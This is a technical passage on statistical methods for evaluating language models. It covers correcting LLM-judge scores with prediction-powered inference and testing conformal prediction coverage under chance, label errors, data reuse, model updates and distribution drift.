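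$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}} .$$

The first variance is of the judge's errors, and the second is of its scores. If the errors vary less than the human labels do and N is large, the interval is narrower than one computed from the human labels alone.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 1,000 unlabelled responses. People label another 100, of which the judge passes 78 and the people pass 70. They disagree on 12 responses, ten passed only by the judge and two passed only by the people. The judge's pass rate on the labelled responses is 8 points too high, so the corrected average is 80 − 8 = 72%.

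| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 responses | 80% | 78% to 82% |
| People alone, 100 responses | 70% | 61% to 79% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 72% | 65% to 79% |

The judge's own interval is by far the narrowest and probably the only one that misses the true value. In this example, the judge and people agree with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.69, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". But Arawjo found that, with ratings from 1 to 5, tests on uncorrected judge scores gave the most false positives when agreement was high, between 0.80 and 0.90 on most measures. This is probably because a consistent bias is easier to mistake for a real difference when there is little noise.

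Bias also may not cancel out when the same judge scores two systems. Arawjo constructed an example in which a judge gave higher scores to long answers, and its scores showed no difference between a standard prompt and one that asked for plainer writing. Correcting the scores with 15 human labels per prompt put the plainer-writing prompt ahead by 1.43 points out of 25, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

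### The bootstrap version and its limits

Zrnic (2024), in *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap*, replaces the variance formula with resampling. Each round has three steps:

1. Resample the labelled responses, keeping each human label with the judge's score for the same response.
2. Resample the unlabelled responses separately.
3. Compute the statistic from the unlabelled judge scores, add the same statistic from the human labels, and subtract the same statistic from the judge's scores on the labelled responses.

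The percentiles of the results give the interval. For an average, this is the same correction as before, but it also works for medians, correlations and other statistics without a new variance formula for each. If the data include several responses to each question, both steps should resample whole questions, and the labelled and unlabelled questions should not overlap.

Zrnic tested the method on galaxy images, proteins, gene expression and census data, but not on judge models. The method's intervals were about as wide as those from the formula, except for median gene expression, where they were clearly narrower. Treating predictions as real measurements gave very narrow intervals for the correlation between age and income, and none of them contained the true value.

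A poor judge can make the corrected interval wider than one from human labels alone. A refinement called power tuning multiplies both judge terms by a weight λ, which is near 0 for an uninformative judge. In the example with 100 labels, the best weight is about 0.71, and it narrows the interval slightly, to between 65% and 78%. Arawjo estimates the equivalent number of human labels as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{n+N}\right)},$$

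where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. Here ρ² is about 0.5, so the 100 labels are worth about 183. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which the labels are worth about one and a half times their number. Below 0.2, the judge adds too little to be worth using.

The correction also requires people to label a random sample of responses, rather than ones that look interesting or easy. They can't use the same labels to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then appear more accurate than it is. Arawjo advises at least 30 labels per model or prompt, and evalstats doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15.

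A small set of labels can cause the same problem as a score of ten out of ten. If the judge agrees with people on all 30 labelled responses, every resample gives a correction of exactly zero, and the interval is calculated as if the judge were perfect. By the Wilson formula, 30 agreements out of 30 are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 11%. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled responses, one where the judge is slightly too generous and one where it is slightly too harsh. This leaves the estimated bias at zero but gives it some uncertainty.

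## Testing the guarantee and finding where it breaks

Suppose a team calibrates prediction sets at an alpha of 0.1, tests them on 200 new questions and finds a correct answer in only 86% of the sets. The shortfall may be bad luck, or one of the guarantee's assumptions may have failed. The team should rule out luck first, because it also affects every later check.

### How far coverage strays by chance

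Suppose the calibration questions are independent draws and no two scores are equal. Replace each score with the share of all possible questions that would score lower. The n results are then independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the threshold's position on this scale is its true coverage. True coverage is therefore the kth smallest of n evenly spread random numbers, where k is again (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. This quantity has a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Apart from a small effect of rounding, its mean is 1 − α and

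$$\text{standard deviation}=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}} .$$

At an alpha of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.03 with 100 calibration questions and 0.01 with 1,000.

The test set adds noise of its own. Even if true coverage were exactly 90%, the coverage measured on 200 test questions would have a standard error of about 0.02. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula that combines the two sources of noise. For one calibration set and m test questions, it is approximately

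$$\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\frac{n+m+1}{m(n+2)}} .$$

If the team calibrated on 100 questions, this is 3.6 percentage points, and a result of 86% is not unusual. With 1,000 calibration questions, it is 2.3 points, and a result of 86% or lower would occur about 6% of the time.

A team that wants 95% confidence that the system it deploys meets its coverage target can use the Beta distribution to choose a higher threshold. This gives the same result as learn-then-test with a single setting. With 100 calibration questions, the threshold moves from the 91st smallest score to the 96th. With 1,000, it moves from the 901st to about the 916th, which is a smaller fraction of the scores.

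Many studies randomly split one dataset about 100 times and average the coverage. This is a sensitive test of the code. With 100 calibration and 200 test questions, the average over 100 splits has a standard deviation of only 0.36 points, so an average of 88% almost certainly means a mistake in the calculation, as the shortfall on NQ-Open probably did. But it doesn't test whether the guarantee will hold in use. Random splitting makes the calibration and test questions exchangeable, and if the score is fixed and has no ties, the coverage depends only on how the shuffle arranges the ranks. Correct code will therefore give about 90% on any dataset, even one that is nothing like the questions real users ask. A test of the deployed system needs questions from its own traffic, preferably from after the calibration date.

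### Groups that the average hides

Prediction sets can meet a 90% coverage target overall and still miss the correct answer on more than half of the hard questions. For example, if coverage is 95% on the easiest nine-tenths of the questions and 45% on the rest, the average is exactly 90%.

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest two checks. The first is to compute coverage separately for each group that matters, such as a language or a topic, and report the lowest figure. The second is to compute coverage for questions grouped by the size of their prediction sets, which doesn't require deciding in advance which groups matter. Sets with a single answer are especially important to check because users are most likely to act on them. The simplest conformal score, 1 minus an option's probability, gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. A cumulative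 score is meant to avoid this.

Small groups make these checks noisy. If a group contains a tenth of 200 test questions, its coverage is measured on only 20, and a figure of 90% has a standard error of 6.7 points. A true coverage of 45% would still stand out, but distinguishing 85% from 90% takes about 150 questions in the group. When many groups are tested, the lowest measured coverage also tends to understate that group's true coverage. If 20 groups of 50 questions all have a true coverage of 90%, the worst will typically show 80% to 82%. A group with low measured coverage therefore needs a second test on new questions.

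If exact queries never repeat, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual query without assumptions about the data. The set for each query would have to include every possible answer, however absurd, at least 90% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by imagining a second world in which there is a tiny probability that the next query is exactly x and its correct answer is an absurd y. The guarantee must hold there too, but a calibration set from that world almost always looks like one from the real world, so the set for x has to include y at least 90% of the time in both worlds. For numerical answers, the intervals have infinite length on average. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median answer to each query.

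A natural compromise is to require 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the queries, without naming the groups. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that calibrating at an alpha of 0.01 achieves this. If a method misses at most 1% of all queries, it can't miss more than 10% of such a group, because those misses alone would exceed 1% of the total. The paper also proves that, for numerical answers, no assumption-free method can do substantially better, so 90% coverage in every such group requires sets about as large as those for 99% coverage overall.

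Separate thresholds for groups that the user names in advance avoid such large sets, but they need more labelled data. At an alpha of 0.1, each group needs about 1,000 calibration questions to get the standard deviation of its coverage down to one percentage point. Dividing 1,000 questions equally among ten groups gives each a standard deviation of about three points. Questions from rare groups are also harder to collect. If a group makes up 1% of traffic, the team needs about 10,000 random queries to find 100 questions from it, unless they can search for them directly.

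The system also has to recognise the group when a query arrives, unless the group is defined by the correct answer. For example, a team may want a filter's prediction sets to include "harmful" for 90% of harmful messages. Angelopoulos and Bates calibrate a separate threshold for each label and compare each candidate label's score with that label's threshold, so the system does not need to know the correct label.

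### Errors in the labels

If a judge model marks the calibration answers, the guarantee is only that the set contains an answer the judge accepts. Let ε be the share of all questions for which the set contains an accepted answer but no correct one. Then

$$P(\text{the set contains a correct answer})\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\varepsilon .$$

True coverage can fall below the target by as much as ε. With alpha at 0.1 and ε at 0.06, the guarantee drops from 90% to 84%. Azizi subtracts his classifier's error rate from coverage in the same way.

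This ε is a rate per question and can be much higher than the judge's error rate per answer. If a set contains five wrong answers and the judge independently accepts each with a probability of 3%, it accepts at least one of them 14% of the time. Filters for long answers have the same problem. Suppose the judge reports no false claims in 90% of the filtered answers, but each of the ten claims left in an answer has a 1% chance of being a false claim that the judge missed. Then only about 81% of the answers are free of false claims.

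An ordinary coverage test can't reveal the judge's errors if the judge used for calibration also marks the test answers, because measured coverage will still be about 90%. People have to re-mark a random sample. Suppose they check 200 sets that the judge counted as covering a correct answer and find no correct answer in 12 of them. The judge's error rate on such sets is then 6%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 3.5% to 10%. If coverage was 90% by the judge's marks, true coverage is about 85%, plus the share of sets that the judge wrongly counted as misses.

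The sample should include answers that the judge accepted. Azizi rechecked answers that his matching rules had rejected but did not check all those they had accepted. Rechecking only rejected answers can raise the measured coverage but never lower it. Wrong rejections are also less dangerous than wrong acceptances, because they loosen the threshold and make the sets larger but leave true coverage at or above the target.

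Using fewer labels from people may therefore be better than using many from a judge. With 200 calibration questions, coverage varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. That is less than the six points lost by using the judge in this example, a loss that more judge labels would not reduce.

### Reusing the calibration data

Choosing a prompt or a scoring rule on the calibration questions breaks exchangeability. A team that keeps the rule with the smallest sets tends to pick one whose threshold is too low by chance. Suppose 20 scoring rules are equally good and their thresholds vary independently. With 100 calibration questions, the rule with the smallest sets would have an average true coverage of about 84.5% instead of 90%. With 1,000 questions, coverage would fall short by about 1.8 points. Real scoring rules tend to make similar errors on the same questions, so the shortfall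 is usually smaller, but the coverage proof no longer limits it.

Choosing alpha after seeing the sets has a similar effect. A team might try several error levels and report the lowest one that keeps the average set size below two answers. If the calibration set happens to give low thresholds, the sets will be smaller, and a low error level is more likely to meet that limit. The team would then tend to claim the highest coverage when its true coverage falls furthest short of the claim.

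The remedy is to use separate data for each purpose. With 1,000 labelled questions, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Use 300 questions to choose the prompt, the score, the grouping of equivalent answers, any separate user groups and alpha.
2. Fix all these choices, then compute the threshold from another 500 questions.
3. Measure coverage once on the remaining 200.

With 500 calibration questions, the standard deviation of true coverage is 1.3 percentage points. If the team changes the prompt because of a disappointing test result, the 200 test questions become tuning data, and the next test needs new ones. Azizi keeps the three sets separate, with 40% of the questions for tuning, 30% for calibration and 30% for testing.

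Reusing calibration data for tuning does not always do much damage. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik et al., 2025) tunes a single number that balances two kinds of uncertainty in intervals for numerical predictions. The standard version tunes and calibrates on the same fifth of the data, and the paper reports that it kept its target coverage across 17 datasets. The paper also tests a version that splits that fifth between tuning and calibration to obtain a stronger theoretical guarantee. Tuning one number leaves little room for overfitting, far less than rewriting a prompt 50 times while watching the calibration results.

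### Changed settings and updated models

A calibrated threshold applies only to the system that produced the calibration scores. Suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the calibrated rule keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2, so the set includes both. Halving the sampling temperature changes the probabilities to about 0.84 and 0.16, which removes the second option. If that option was correct, the set no longer contains the right answer, even though the question and the model's weights are the same.

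Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured this effect in eight small models on four tests with fixed answer options. They combined four temperatures with three levels of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. In one comparison on MMLU-Pro, the deployed models used four-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, with a coverage target of 90%. Calibrating with those same settings gave an average coverage of 90.2%. Calibrating with the other 11 combinations gave 63.9% on average and 50.8% at worst.

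The failures occurred mostly at low temperatures, and aggressive quantization made them worse. But the same kind of mismatch did little harm for some models and datasets, and coverage sometimes rose above the target. A team therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to test its own system. A similar mismatch arises when the threshold comes from another model's answers, as in the study of retrieved documents that used GPT-4's answers to calibrate a filter for a small model.

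Whether the guarantee holds can depend on the context around a question as well as on the settings. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) found that a guarantee calibrated on models answering alone can fail when the models are under social pressure.

After a known change, the simplest remedy is to run the calibration questions through the new system and compute a new threshold. The existing reference answers are still valid, although someone may have to mark new free-text responses. If the settings vary and the team can't tell which are in use, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately for each combination and using the highest threshold. A higher threshold can only raise coverage, so the guarantee holds for every combination calibrated, but the sets are larger than most combinations need. Pooling the calibration data gives smaller sets, but it guarantees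 coverage only on average across combinations, and only if the deployed system uses them in the same proportions as the pooled data.

Unannounced updates are harder to handle because the team may not notice them. As a precaution, the team can run a fixed list of questions every week and compare the scores and set sizes with earlier ones. This needs no labels, but it can only show that something has changed, not whether coverage is still adequate.

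### New users and gradual drift

When the mix of queries changes, the old calibration data may still be usable. Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration questions that have become more common. Let w(x) be the probability of query x in the new population divided by its probability in the old one. Calibration question i gets the weight

$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x)},$$

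where x is the new query. The threshold is the lowest score at which the weights of all calibration scores up to that point add up to at least 1 − α. If the population has not changed, every weight is 1/(n + 1), and this is the ordinary rule.

Suppose the insurer calibrated on 50 questions about home insurance and 50 about cars, but 90% of new questions are about cars. Each car question then has a w of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each home question has a w of 0.2. The cost is a smaller effective sample, given by

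$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is 61 here instead of 100. (Angelopoulos and Bates leave out the square in the numerator, which is correct only if the weights add up to 1.) If just five of the 100 calibration questions had been about cars, each would have a w of 18 and the effective sample size would be about 6. A new car question would itself carry 15% of the total weight, more than alpha, so its threshold would be infinite and its set would contain every candidate.

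The method assumes that only the mix of queries has changed. If the insurer changes a rule, old questions have new correct answers, and reweighting the old data can't correct for that. Weighting doesn't help with a changed temperature either, because the queries are the same and every w is 1. The proof also requires the true value of w, which is easy to calculate for two kinds of insurance but hard to estimate for free text. *Beyond Surface Statistics* argues that similarity between prompts is often a poor guide to what makes a model reliable.

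When the change is gradual and its form is unknown, the team can give recent examples more weight. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a bound for weights fixed in advance. Let dᵢ, between 0 and 1, measure how far the distribution behind example i differs from the current one, and let w̃ᵢ be the example's share of the total weight, with the new example counted as 1. Coverage is then at least

$$1-\alpha-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i d_i .$$

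Suppose each new example adds 0.0001 to the difference. Using the latest 1,000 examples could then reduce coverage by about ten points, while using the latest 200 could reduce it by about two. But coverage also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about two points for 200 examples and one point for 1,000. The team could instead multiply each example's weight by 0.99 whenever a new one arrives, which gives an effective sample size of about 199. Because the true differences are unknown, the team can use the bound to understand the trade-off but not to promise a specific level of coverage.

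Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, instead adjusts the working error level after every answer:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{miss}_t).$$

Here missₜ is 1 if the set for question t missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With alpha at 0.1 and γ at 0.01, every miss lowers the working level by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and every success raises it by 0.001. One miss therefore cancels nine successes, so the working level is steady only when 10% of the sets miss.

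Adding up the updates over T questions gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{miss}_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The working level stays close to the range from 0 to 1. If it drops below 0, the set contains everything and can't miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the level falls. So in this example, the average miss rate is within about nine percentage points of the target after 1,000 questions and within one after 10,000, whatever happens to the queries or the model.

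This result does not assume exchangeability, but it requires someone to find out soon after each answer whether the set contained a correct one. That is realistic for code that a program tests automatically, but not for a help desk whose customers seldom report errors. The largest possible set must also contain a correct answer, which it won't if the model never sampled one. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so coverage can fall below the target in some weeks if it is above the target in others.

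### Layer-wise scores under domain shift

A score that behaves similarly on old and new questions would lose less coverage in the first place. *Beyond Surface Statistics* looks for such a score inside the model. At every layer, it compares how probable the model finds its own response with and without the question:

$$I_\ell=H_\ell(y\mid\text{no question})-H_\ell(y\mid x),$$

where H is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens, read from layer ℓ. A large value means that the question made the response much more probable at that layer. The method adds up the values over all layers, rescales the totals within each question and averages them over the responses that give the same answer. The final reliability score is the mean of this average and the answer's frequency among the samples.

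The main test used MMLU-Pro and five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, calibrating on one subject and testing on another. Compared with SConU-Pro, which uses only the model's outputs, the layer-wise score reduced the miss rate from 14.4% to 11.9% and the average set size from 2.17 to 1.80 answers, averaged over the models. Both measures improved for every model. When questions were grouped by set size, the miss rate also improved for four of the five models but became slightly worse for Vicuna-13B.

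Smaller sets with fewer misses are an improvement, since a looser threshold would have reduced misses only by making the sets larger. But a miss rate of 11.9% is still too high for a user who needs at most 10%, and the paper does not claim to restore the guarantee under domain shift. The gains were also less consistent when the subject stayed the same. On CoQA, a dataset of questions about short passages, the sets became smaller but the miss rate rose very slightly for both models tested.

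### From symptom to test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage is a few points off on one small test | Chance | Compare the gap with the standard deviation for these calibration and test sizes |
| The average over many random splits is clearly below target | A mistake in computing the threshold | Check the code on 19 scores with a threshold worked out by hand |
| Overall coverage is on target, but one kind of user complains | Uneven coverage between groups | Measure coverage by group and by set size, then confirm a bad result on new questions |
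| The judge reports 90%, but readers find more wrong answers | The judge accepts wrong answers | Have people mark a random sample of the sets that the judge counted as covered |
| Coverage was on target during development but is lower on untouched questions from the same source | Reuse of the calibration data | Fix every choice, then calibrate and test again on new data |
| Coverage or set size changes suddenly | A model update or altered settings | Run the calibration questions through the current system and compare the scores |
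| Coverage falls slowly | New users, new topics or outdated reference answers | Label a sample of recent queries and compare it with the calibration set |
| Nearly every set contains all the candidates | Too few calibration questions, or too many for which the model sampled no correct answer | Count both before changing the score |
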